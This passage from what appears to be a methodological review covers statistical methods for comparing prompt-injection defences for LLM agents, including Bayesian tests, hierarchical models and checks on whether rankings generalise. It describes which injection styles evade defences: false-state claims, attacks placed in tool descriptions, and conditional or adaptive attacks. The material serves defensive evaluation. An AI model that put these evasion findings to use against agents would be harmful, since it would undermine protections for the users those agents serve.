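| Chain-of-lure, one turn | 75% | 7% |
| Chain-of-lure, several turns | 100% | 54% |
| AutoRAN | 88% | 54% |

The average fall is 64 points, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.004. A Wilcoxon test on the same five differences gives 0.0625, the lowest value it can reach with five pairs, so the t-test's lower p-value again depends on its assumption of normality. Each family also had at least 100 prompts, and a McNemar test within a family could use all of them. A fall from 82% to 7% in one family would be significant, but only as evidence about that family.

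## Bayesian comparison of defences

Bayesian analysis gives the probability that one defence is better than another, but it needs a prior for each attack success rate (ASR). People often misread a p-value as this probability.

### Two beta distributions

Suppose attacks succeed in 0 of 100 cases against defence J and in 3 of another 100 cases against defence K. Fisher's exact test, which compares rates from separate samples, gives p = 0.25. A simple Bayesian analysis gives a 94% probability that J has the lower true ASR.

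The Bayesian analysis describes each rate with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). After k successes in n cases, a prior of Beta(a, b) becomes a posterior of Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b act like successes and failures from an earlier test. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). It gives J a posterior of Beta(1, 101) and K a posterior of Beta(4, 98), and then

P(J's rate is higher) = (98 × 99 × 100 × 101) / (199 × 200 × 201 × 202) = 6.1%

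Fisher's test starts by assuming that J and K are equally good. In that case, all three successes would occur with K 12.3% of the time. Doubling this to include the opposite result, where all three occur with J, gives a p-value of 0.25.

The two analyses give different results mainly because Fisher's p-value counts both directions and the full probability of the observed split. A one-sided mid-p value, which counts one direction and half of that probability, is 6.2%, almost the same as the posterior probability of 6.1%.

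The remaining difference is that the p-value measures how unusual the data would be if the defences were equal, while the posterior compares "J is better" with "K is better". The posterior gives exact equality no probability, which is a poor assumption if K is J with one sentence reworded. If half of the prior probability goes to exact equality, the probability that J is better falls from 94% to 13%.

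Near zero, the answer also depends on the shape of the prior:

| Prior | Prior mean | J's estimated ASR | Probability that J is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.0% | 94% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 0.8% | 94% |
| Beta(2, 38) | 5% | 1.4% | 89% |

The choice of a matters here, but the prior mean matters little, since the second and third rows agree. With a = 0.5, the prior puts much of its probability near zero, so a perfect score looks like strong evidence of a nearly perfect defence. With a = 2, rates very close to zero are implausible under the prior.

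### The region of practical equivalence

The 94% probability that J is better than K includes cases where J is better by only a hundredth of a point. Researchers can exclude such cases by choosing a region of practical equivalence, a range around zero containing the differences they consider too small to matter. With uniform priors and a region of 1 point either way, the probability is 84% that J is practically better, 14% that the two are practically equivalent, and 2% that K is practically better.

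Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, recommend Bayesian comparison and urge machine-learning researchers to abandon significance tests. They object that two methods are practically never exactly equal, so enough data will make any difference significant. They compared two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, on a hepatitis dataset. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100, yet the posterior for the difference lay entirely within 1 point of zero. They also object that a non-significant result does not show whether two methods are equivalent, and that the p-value depends on how many results the researcher planned to collect.

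They then ran both kinds of analysis on 540 comparisons of classifiers, requiring a 95% posterior probability for any conclusion.

| | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 significant comparisons | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| 341 non-significant comparisons | 0 | 74 | 267 |

These results are a good argument for using the region, but a weaker one for using Bayesian statistics. With the prior that Benavoli and colleagues used on single datasets, the posterior is numerically the same t distribution that the ordinary test uses. A researcher who checked whether a confidence interval lay inside or outside the same region would reach nearly the same decisions. It is also less safe to assume that exact equality never happens when comparing defences, because a filter that never flags anything leaves the ASR unchanged.

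Arawjo keeps a frequentist approach in evalstats but acknowledges that one of the intervals the package recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods. He thinks the choice between the two matters less than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

For results from several settings, Benavoli and colleagues offer a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test:

1. Take the difference between two defences in each setting, and add one imaginary setting where the difference is zero.
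2. Give the settings random weights that add up to 1. The imaginary setting has half the prior weight of a real one.
3. Average the differences for every pair of settings, including each setting with itself. Add the product of the pair's weights to one of three totals, depending on whether the average is below, inside or above the region of practical equivalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of draws in which a total is the largest is the probability of that conclusion.

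On 54 datasets, the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of about 0.000001 for the difference between naive Bayes and AODE. The Bayesian test, with a 1-point region of practical equivalence, was less conclusive, giving a 90% probability that AODE is practically better and a 10% probability that the two are equivalent. For AODE and another classifier, hidden naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.65, which supports no conclusion, but the Bayesian test gave a 96% probability of equivalence.

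The Bayesian test can overstate certainty when there are few settings. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Sandwich lowered the ASR of each of the five models by 3.1 to 10.0 points. An ordinary Wilcoxon test on five models cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, but the Bayesian test gives a 99.9% probability that Sandwich is practically better than no defence. Much of that certainty comes from the imaginary setting. If the difference there strongly favours no defence instead of being zero, the probability drops to 93%. On Benavoli and colleagues' 54 datasets, moving the difference in the imaginary setting to either extreme changed the 90% probability by less than a point.

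Spotlighting had a small but detectable gain in the case bootstrap, and the same Bayesian test gives a probability of about three in four that it lowers ASR by a practically relevant amount.

### A hierarchical model

The signed-rank test uses one number per setting and ignores how precise it is. A hierarchical model uses every run. For an attack on case c in setting s with defence d, let p be the chance of success. Then

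log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + defence_d + setting_s + case_c + interaction_ds

The left side is the log odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- The defence term is how much a defence changes the log odds on average.
- The setting term allows for some models or attack types being easier to exploit than others.
- The case term is the same for every run on a case, so the analysis does not mistake 80 related runs for 80 independent ones.
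- The interaction term allows a defence to do better or worse in a particular setting than its average suggests.

The model assumes that the terms of each kind come from a common bell curve, and it estimates the width of that curve from the data. This leads to partial pooling, in which the estimate for one setting borrows information from the others. DRIFT-iso's effect on the five models in Zhang and colleagues' data shows how it works:

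| Model | ASR without defence | ASR with DRIFT-iso | Change in log odds | Standard error | Change after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 7.8% | −1.27 | 0.12 | −1.16 |
| Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 7.5% | −1.16 | 0.12 | −1.11 |
| GLM-5 | 12.9% | 5.0% | −1.03 | 0.14 | −1.04 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 7.5% | −0.95 | 0.12 | −1.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 5.2% | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.96 |

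1. The average change is −1.05, and the five changes have a variance of 0.031.
2. Noise alone would produce a variance of about 0.017, the average of the squared standard errors. The remaining 0.014 is an estimate of how much the effect really differs between models.
3. Each model's own result gets a weight of 0.014 / (0.014 + its squared standard error). For Sonnet 4.5 this is about 0.4.
4. The pooled estimate moves towards the average accordingly. For Sonnet 4.5 it is 0.4 × (−0.82) + 0.6 × (−1.05) = −0.96.

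The figures are rough because the standard errors here assume that runs are independent. A full Bayesian analysis estimates all the terms together and averages over the plausible values of each variance, instead of fixing the two variances at 0.014 and 0.017.

The variation in DRIFT-iso's effect also depends on the scale. The effect ranges from 5.9 to 15.4 percentage points, but it varies much less in log odds, because most of the percentage-point variation comes from how vulnerable the undefended models were.

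Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, report that estimating all datasets jointly gives a smaller error than taking each dataset's average separately. Partial pooling also reduces the effect of lucky results that make a defence look best. In the invented example of 29 equally good defences, the best one had a measured ASR of about 12%, although its true ASR was 20%. A hierarchical model would find hardly more spread among the 29 results than noise produces, so it would move the estimate for that defence most of the way back to 20%.

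### Interaction variance and the best defence

The standard deviation of the interaction terms, τ, shows how far a ranking can be trusted from one setting to the next. If two defences differ by g in average log odds, the chance that their order is reversed in a new setting of the same kind is

P(reversed) = Φ(−g / (τ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If τ is zero, the order never changes. If τ is much larger than g, the average ranking is little better than a coin toss for any particular setting.

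DRIFT-iso had a lower ASR than Sandwich on four of the five models. The exception was Sonnet 4.5, where the ASR was 5.2% with DRIFT-iso and 4.7% with Sandwich. The average gap is 0.44 and τ is about 0.25, so the chance of a reversal on a new model is about 10%. Allowing for uncertainty in the gap raises that chance to about 15%. The same calculation gives a 97% probability that DRIFT-iso is better on average over models like these. A paper could therefore report either 97% or 85% for "DRIFT-iso is better", depending on whether the claim is about the average or the next model.

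To find the probability that a defence is best, researchers draw many sets of parameters from the posterior. In each draw, they convert the log odds to ASRs and average each defence's ASRs over cases and settings. A defence's probability of being best is the share of draws in which it has the lowest average ASR. Researchers can also model benign utility and exclude from each draw any defence whose utility falls below the minimum.

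The intervals published by Zhang and colleagues are enough for a rough Bayesian comparison. With a minimum utility of 90%, the probability of being the best defence is about 87% for DRIFT-iso, 10% for DRIFT-full and 2% for Sandwich. DRIFT-full has nearly the same ASR as DRIFT-iso but only about a 27% chance of meeting the minimum. This calculation treats each interval as an independent normal distribution and ignores that the defences were tested on shared cases, which the full model would account for.

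### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for such models and applies it to three capability evaluations.

In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% (44 to 49) on coding and 84% (83 to 85) on reasoning. Pooling all the questions would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES put the overall figure midway between the two domains, which is sensible if both matter equally. However, averaging the two percentages gives the same figure.

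Luettgau and colleagues also warn that conventional standard errors were much narrower than the Bayesian intervals. This comparison is misleading because a range of one standard error either side of the estimate is only about a 68% confidence interval. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for coding would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the Bayesian interval. With thousands of questions, the hierarchical model barely changes the width of the interval.

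The second evaluation compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and the Bayesian intervals led to conclusions similar to those from t-tests. The Bayesian model had no term for individual questions, so it did not account for the pairing between two systems' answers to the same question.

The third is closest to defence testing. Four language models attempted 165 agent tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with about ten attempts per task and configuration. On most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. Attacks on defended systems often show the same all-or-nothing pattern.

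A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares these models with a bootstrap that resamples clusters. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. Stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that pulls estimates towards a common value will be stable even if that value is wrong.

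### Prompts that resemble each other

Hierarchical models usually need someone to specify which cases are related. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer these relationships from the text of the prompts in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They convert each prompt to a vector that represents its meaning and group similar vectors, treating the number of groups as unknown. All prompts in a group share one success probability, and each group counts equally in the final score.

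The team tested this on four sets of attacks from Garak, a security-testing tool, with 25 runs on each of two small language models. Prediction errors were 4% to 73% lower than with methods that ignore the grouping. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The correction could change how two models compared. For attacks that use terminal control codes, the simple averages were 31% for the Mamba model and 21% for Pythia. After the correction, they were 26% and 24%. When people labelled the groups by hand, the order reversed, with Mamba at 20% and Pythia at 23%.

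Part of this change comes from weighting groups equally instead of prompts, which estimates a different quantity. Pythia's corrected interval was less than one percentage point wide, while the ordinary one ran from 13% to 28%, even though the method had found fewer independent samples. The narrow interval describes the success rate on the groups in this benchmark and leaves out the uncertainty from drawing new groups, which usually matters more for a defence.

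### Stopping early

Running every attack ten times is wasteful if three runs are enough to show which defence is better. But a team that checks its p-value after each batch and stops at the first one below 0.05 will get too many false positives, about 14% with five evenly spaced checks. A Bayesian posterior needs no adjustment for when data collection stopped, provided the model and prior are right. But with a flat prior, stopping as soon as either defence has a 97.5% probability of being better is nearly the same as stopping at p < 0.05, and gives nearly the same false-positive rate.

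It is safer to stop when an estimate is precise enough, whichever defence is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) does this with software called optstop, which stops sampling when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability. In nine evaluations with about 2,000 planned trials each, a target width of 5 points reduced the number of trials by 57% to 97% (59% to 84% for yes-or-no outcomes). Scores differed from the full run by 0.6 points on average.

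These savings are relative to a plan of ten runs per question, where later runs add little. A 5-point interval is also too wide for many comparisons of defences, because the difference between two defences with such intervals has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

Low success rates are a particular risk because the interval narrows quickly when no attack succeeds. In a beta-binomial model with a uniform prior, 81 failed attacks in a row are enough to reach the 5-point target, yet an attack that works 1% of the time would fail 81 times in a row with probability 44%. Pilditch's software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. With that rule, reaching the target in the same model would take 416 failures in a row, which the 1% attack would produce with probability 1.5%. None of the nine evaluations had a rate low enough to trigger the rule,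 but Pilditch tested it separately.

Choosing which case to run next can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a beta distribution for each prompt and estimates how many prompts have a success rate above some threshold. After each run, the method picks the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty in that number. It took 43% to 44% fewer runs than dividing them equally among prompts on two agent benchmarks, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. It saved almost no runs on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, because the model gave nearly all of them the same response. Savings are likely to be similarly small for strong defences, since few cases will be uncertain.

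### When credible intervals overlap

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend declaring no winner between language models if their credible intervals overlap. Luettgau and colleagues use a similar rule, but also call two systems equivalent if one interval lies completely inside the other.

The first rule, which requires that the two intervals not overlap, is too strict. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 of those standard errors. The gap's standard error is √2 times as large, so the gap must exceed 2.77 of its own standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.006. By Hariri and colleagues' formula, the ranking then has a 99.7% probability of being correct, but a gap of 1.645 of its standard errors is enough for 95%. A difference that an ordinary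 test would detect 80% of the time would pass the overlap rule only 51% of the time.

The loss is worse when defences are tested on the same cases. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the rule distinguishes only four defences from no defence when applied to the published confidence intervals, while the paired case bootstrap distinguishes six.

The rule for equivalence has a more serious flaw, since it is easier to satisfy when data are sparse. Suppose attacks succeed in 2 of 10 cases against one defence and 100 of 1,000 against another. The first interval runs from roughly 5% to 50% and the second from 8% to 12%. The second lies inside the first, so the defences would count as equivalent under the rule, although their true rates could differ by 30 points or more. To support a claim of equivalence, researchers need to show that nearly all of the posterior for the difference lies inside the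 region of practical equivalence.

### Priors, few settings and poor fit

The prior on how much settings differ is often the most influential one in a hierarchical model. In two of its three examples, HiBayES gives the relevant standard deviations a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which puts about 95% of the probability below 0.2 in log odds. Data from thousands of questions can outweigh this prior, but data from a few dozen attacks per setting may not. For DRIFT-iso and Sandwich, τ was about 0.25, and the same prior would give only about a 1% chance of a larger value. On a small defence benchmark, this prior could hide variation between settings that would reverse a ranking.

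More runs per setting do not solve this, because the number of settings limits how precisely the data can determine τ. With five settings, a 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if each setting's result is exact. With three, it runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate.

Priors can also come from earlier results. Hariri and colleagues suggest using an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, used results from six reference models to rank new models using about 20 questions. This is riskier for defences because researchers tend to publish the tests in which their defence did well, often against weak attacks, so a prior built from those papers would favour the defence. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) advises researchers to state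 and justify their hierarchical model and priors. Rerunning the analysis with two or three reasonable alternatives shows whether the choice changes the conclusions.

A posterior predictive check tests how well a model fits by comparing data simulated from it with the real data. For example, attacks on a single part of the agent's decision succeeded against CaMeL about 85 times in 6,715 runs. If every case were equally vulnerable, about 55 of the 90 cases would have at least one success, but only 16 did. A model without a case term would therefore be far too confident about CaMeL.

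Even the model with a case term assumes that a defence changes the log odds by the same amount in every case within a setting. Progent helped in some cases and hurt in others, so the model also needs an interaction between defence and case. Without it, the interval for Progent's effect would be too narrow. Repeated runs may also vary more than the model allows. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found more variation than binomial sampling predicts on a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark, and adding one parameter for the extra variation markedly improved the fit.

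Software for these models reports whether its random draws have converged, for example through a statistic called R-hat, which should be close to 1. This check is necessary, but a badly chosen model can easily pass it.

### When the extra work is worthwhile

Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Benavoli and colleagues report that the Bayesian signed-rank test takes less than a second and a hierarchical model of 5,400 results takes about three minutes. Most of the time goes into choosing the terms and priors, checking the fit and explaining the result.

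For two defences on one benchmark with a few hundred cases, a paired confidence interval gives much the same answer as a hierarchical model and takes less work. A hierarchical model is more useful when there are many settings with few runs in each, defences have missing or unequal amounts of data, or each agent run is expensive. It also suits a developer who has to choose one defence and wants the probability that the choice is right. With only three or four settings, the beta-binomial comparison within each one is easier to justify than a model whose main conclusion depends on the prior for τ.

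## Whether a ranking holds in untested settings

On the task-tampering benchmark, DRIFT-iso lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by 10.4 points, with a 95% interval of 7.8 to 13.3. Chance in which cases were sampled can't explain a gap that large. But in the same data, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 7.9% for marketplace attacks that misstate the meaning of an observed value, both with DRIFT-iso and with no defence.

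The interval covers new cases from the same mix of attacks, models and environments, but not a change in the mix. The average might therefore not apply where a developer uses the defence.

### When the order reverses

A defence and a setting interact if the difference between two defences depends on the setting. Two defences and two kinds of attack from Zhang and colleagues' data show the most serious form, in which the order reverses:

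| | ASR with Sandwich | ASR with DRIFT-iso | Sandwich minus DRIFT-iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that state a new objective | 6.3% | 2.4% | +3.9 points |
| Attacks on the meaning of an observed value | 7.4% | 9.5% | −2.1 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

(6.3 − 2.4) − (7.4 − 9.5) = 6.0 points

With no interaction this would be zero, and one row would be enough to compare the defences. Here the better defence depends on the mix of attacks. DRIFT-iso has the lower average ASR only if more than 2.1/6.0, or 35%, of attacks state a new objective. A benchmark's designers choose that share, but after deployment attackers do. (The reversal itself is uncertain, because DRIFT-iso's 9.5% has an interval from 5.9% to 13.5%.)

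A moderate interaction measured in percentage points can disappear in log odds, but a reversal in the defences' ranking between settings will remain, because both scales order the defences the same way within each setting.

### Attack types and environments

DRIFT-iso's weakness against false claims is better established. It cut ASR from 15.0% to 2.4% for attacks that state a new objective, but only from 18.6% to 12.1% for attacks that assert a false current state. With DRIFT-iso, ASR was therefore 9.7 points higher for false-state attacks (paired difference, 5.9 to 14.0). It was already 3.6 points higher without a defence, so the interaction between defence and attack type is about 6 points. DRIFT-iso would appear to prevent 84% of successful attacks on a benchmark with only new-objective attacks, but 35% on one with only false-state attacks.

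The gap between the two rates appeared in all three environments and all five models, ranging from 6.6 to 13.1 points across the models. It persisted when the attacks were reworded. The cause is fairly clear. DRIFT-iso depends on recognising injected text, and false claims about the current state or the meaning of a value look like the ordinary data that the agent needs for its task. On the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, DRIFT-iso completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that state an objective, but only 26% to 34% of those false claims.

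Progent's effect depended on the environment. The attack success rate fell by 8.4 points in the office environment but rose by 1.7 points in software operations and 0.9 in the marketplace. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these changes. If cases vary as much within each environment as in the whole benchmark, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the office drop is clear but the two increases could be chance.

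Even the gain in the office environment may not mean that Progent protected the agents. Agents with Progent completed fewer than half of the ordinary office tasks, compared with almost 90% in the other two environments. On the two models examined, Progent blocked only 6% to 8% of the harmful tool calls that agents attempted. Many office attacks probably failed because the agent never got far enough to make the harmful call.

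### Moving the same attack

A ranking can change even if the wording of the attack stays the same. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on the four task suites of AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark. They placed the same attack text either in a tool's output, where most benchmarks put it, or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. They kept the user's task, the attacker's goal and the success check the same.

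Moving the attack from tool outputs to tool descriptions reversed the ranking of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in tool outputs. If those runs were independent, a Clopper–Pearson interval would put its true ASR in that setting below 1%, but the same attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time on average in tool descriptions.

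Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two surfaces. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one surface gave little information about its rank on the other.

Sakib and colleagues counted reversals from the measured rates, so some of the 35 are noise between nearly equal models. The margin of error for a pair is roughly 10 points, and 18 of the reversals in their published results have gaps larger than 10 points on both surfaces. Ten of those 18 involve Gemini 3 Flash. Of the 66 pairs without that model, 24 still change order. All the attacks used one template, so the share could be different for other wordings.

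The study also tested three defences, on three models and the banking suite:

| | ASR, attack in tool output | ASR, attack in tool description | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request, as Sandwich does, helped only when the attack was in a tool's output. The small increases in the third column could be noise, but they don't suggest a benefit. The tool filter stopped both kinds of attack by withholding tools, which left the agent unable to do most of its ordinary work.

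### Defences outside their original benchmarks

Developers usually report results on benchmarks they chose themselves. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran eight existing defences on 13 datasets they selected and on six other benchmarks.

The comparison across the 13 datasets is cleaner because the model (Qwen3-4B) and the attack methods stayed the same. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, one standard type of attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence and never with PromptGuard, a classifier that detects injections. On GovReport, which asks for summaries of long government reports, the same type of attack succeeded 89% of the time with no defence and 83% of the time with PromptGuard.

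Utility varied in the same way. DataSentinel, another detector, kept 99% utility on SQuAD when nobody attacked. On a task of finding a passage in a long text, utility fell from 100% to 8% because the detector rejected most of the harmless documents.

False claims were again much harder to stop than instructions. On a set of questions with retrieved documents, PISanitizer, which removes suspected injections, cut the ASR of directly stated instructions from 49% to 10%. When the planted text contained false claims that led to a wrong answer, PISanitizer cut ASR only from 81% to 67%. This supports Zhang and colleagues' finding, using different defences, tasks and models.

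The ASRs on the six other benchmarks were:

| | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP | OPI | SEP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% | 44% | 72% | 44.0% |
| PISanitizer | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% | 4% | 3% | 10.3% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2.2% |
| DataFilter | 0% | 8% | 3% | 27% | 7% | 1% | 7.7% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 6% | 1% | 37% | 31% | 69% | 24.8% |
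| DataSentinel | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% | 0% | 29% | 21.2% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Attention Tracker | 1% | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |

PISanitizer works well on five of the benchmarks but not at all on WASP, which tests web agents. WASP has only 84 cases, but that is enough to rule out a reduction in attack success like those on the other five. The defences with the lowest average attack success also lowered utility when there was no attack. Attention Tracker cut average utility on the 13 datasets from 74% to 15%, and SecAlign++ cut it to 58%.

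The benchmarks differ in both their tasks and the models tested. Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o for AgentDojo and AgentDyn but the much smaller Qwen3-4B for OPI and SEP. PromptArmor did well on the first two and badly on the other two, but this table can't show whether the tasks or the models caused the difference. To separate the two effects, a team would have to run each model on each benchmark.

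### Agents with a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line. The benchmark combines 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a system, with 56 attacks hidden in places like files, configuration settings and terminal output. Across 19 undefended models, the average attack success rate was 19.6%.

The team tested five defences on five models, using attacks and tasks with an unusually high ASR of 58.2%. Telling the model to follow only the user's original instruction, with a reminder after every step, lowered ASR to 14.3%. Paraphrasing everything the agent read into neutral statements lowered average ASR by 16.3 points, but ASR rose by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 on Qwen2.5-14B. Those two increases are weak evidence of harm, because the paraphrasing runs covered only seven of the ten tasks on both models.

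The benchmark also shows that versions of the same defence can perform differently. CaMeL had by far the lowest ASR on the task-tampering benchmark. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues adapted its main idea to a command-line agent and found that ASR changed by −3.5 to +4.2 points across five models, with no change distinguishable from zero. Their version of Progent did no better, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the ASR rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Both studies had to rebuild these defences for their own agents, so the results may differ because of the code as well as the setting.

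Some effects did carry over. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had an ASR of 11.5% on INFUSE, against 25.8% for the Llama model it was built on. In a larger pair of models, the ASR was 7.8% with the training and 29.6% without it. Together with the low rates for SecAlign++ in the table above, these results are fairly good evidence that SecAlign training improves security on more than one benchmark.

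The software around a model also affects whether attacks succeed. The team took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their own simple agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. This low rate overstates the effect of the software, because the team repeated only successful attacks, and some of those would probably have failed on a second try in the original agent.

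### Attacks that benchmarks rarely include

All of these studies could find interactions only among the attacks they ran. *The Devil is in the Context* classifies injections by nine properties with two categories each, and checks which categories appear in nine benchmarks. Most attacks are a single visible passage of plain text that asks for something immediately. The benchmarks seldom test attacks that:

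- are hidden from the user
- are split between several documents
- take effect only under a stated condition
- change what an agent stores for later tasks

Gaps are larger for combinations of properties. Any two properties can combine in four ways, which gives 144 combinations. Nineteen of these appear in no benchmark, including 15 of the 36 that pair two of the less common categories. These counts understate the gaps, because a combination counts as covered if even one benchmark has one example of it.

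A benchmark can also be too easy to rank defences. The same study tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 40 AgentDojo cases, with no defence and with four different defences, and ASR was 0% every time. It then made 40 new versions of these cases, in which the attack was conditional and altered the content of the user's own task. On the new versions, ASR was 17.5% with no defence, 20% with a defence called MELON, 7.5% with either PromptArmor or a DeBERTa classifier, and 2.5% with CaMeL.

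The new versions show that the 0% results came from the choice of attacks, but 40 cases are too few for a ranking. Three attacks succeeded against PromptArmor and seven succeeded with no defence. Even if those three were among the seven, the difference would have a McNemar mid-p value of 0.06. Only CaMeL, which allowed one successful attack, differs significantly from having no defence.

The lack of adaptive attackers is an even larger gap in most comparisons. Geng and colleagues found that, against most defences, attacks adapted to the defence succeed far more often than fixed ones, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same.

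### Checks with the settings at hand

No calculation can substitute for testing defences against a kind of attack that researchers left out, but four checks can show how much a ranking depends on the settings they did test.

The simplest check is to leave out one setting at a time and recompute the ranking. Across the six benchmarks in the table above, PromptGuard has a slightly lower average ASR than PISanitizer, 8.7% against 10.3%. Without WASP, the web-agent benchmark, PISanitizer is clearly ahead, at 4.8% against 10.0%. Leaving out any other benchmark does not change their order. A paper should therefore not call either defence better without mentioning web agents.

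Sakib and colleagues used a similar check to predict which surface of a model would be more vulnerable. For each model, they picked a surface using three suites and tested the choice on the fourth. The choice was correct in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 60% for always choosing tool outputs, so the other suites helped. Predictions based on other companies' models did worse than always choosing tool outputs. A model's results may therefore carry over to new tasks even if they don't carry over to another company's models.

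Researchers can also report the worst setting beside the mean. PISanitizer's mean ASR of 10.3% is much less reassuring given its 38% on WASP. They should also report the ASR with no defence in that setting, because a high ASR may only mean that the setting is hard to defend. The worst result across many settings tends to look bad partly by chance, so a fair comparison requires testing defences in the same settings with similar numbers of cases.

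A third check is to split the settings into halves, rank the defences in each half and correlate the ranks. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order. Six benchmarks can form two groups of three in ten ways. For the eight defences in the table, the correlation averages about 0.6 over the ten splits and ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. It is lowest when the three benchmarks for tool-calling agents are in one group and WASP, OPI and SEP are in the other. Splitting the benchmarks by kind of setting is more informative than splitting them at random, because random halves mix the kinds of setting that a user may need to tell apart.

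The last check is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the result in one new setting. If a defence lowers ASR by an average of x̄ points in N settings, and these reductions have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/N)

where t comes from the t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. DRIFT-iso's reductions in the three environments were 10.6, 14.5 and 6.3 points, so x̄ = 10.5, s = 4.1 and t = 4.30. The same data then support three very different intervals:

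| Claim about DRIFT-iso's reduction in ASR | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Average on new cases in these three environments | 7.8 to 13.3 |
| Average over many environments like these | 0.3 to 20.7 |
| Result in one new environment | −9.9 to 30.8 |

Much of the last interval's width comes from having only three environments. The margin is 5.0 times s with three settings, 2.8 times with six and 2.4 times with ten. It never falls below 1.96 times s, because new settings would still differ even if researchers knew the average exactly. Testing more settings may still not give a useful answer. PISanitizer lowered ASR by an average of 34 points on the six benchmarks, but its prediction interval runs from −29 to 96.

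The formula assumes that the settings are a random sample from a bell curve, which is rarely true of hand-picked benchmarks. It also treats every setting's result as equally precise, whereas a hierarchical model can allow for differences in precision. With either method, the interval applies only to new settings of the same general kind, so it doesn't cover attacks through a channel nobody tested.

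### When the settings are known

A developer whose system has one model, one set of tools and one kind of task needs no prediction interval or rank test over environments, as long as those settings stay fixed. An ordinary paired comparison on cases from that system is enough, and a poor result on someone else's benchmark is irrelevant. If there are several known settings, the developer can weight each by its share of real use. Local results can also justify rejecting a defence with a good average. On INFUSE, paraphrasing lowered the average ASR over five models, but the results give no evidence that it would help a developer who uses only GPT-4o-mini.

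The argument is weaker for attacks, because the developer doesn't choose them. An attacker who finds that instructions fail can try false claims, or move the text from a tool's output to its description. The worst result among the attacks the system is exposed to is therefore a better guide than an average over an assumed mix.

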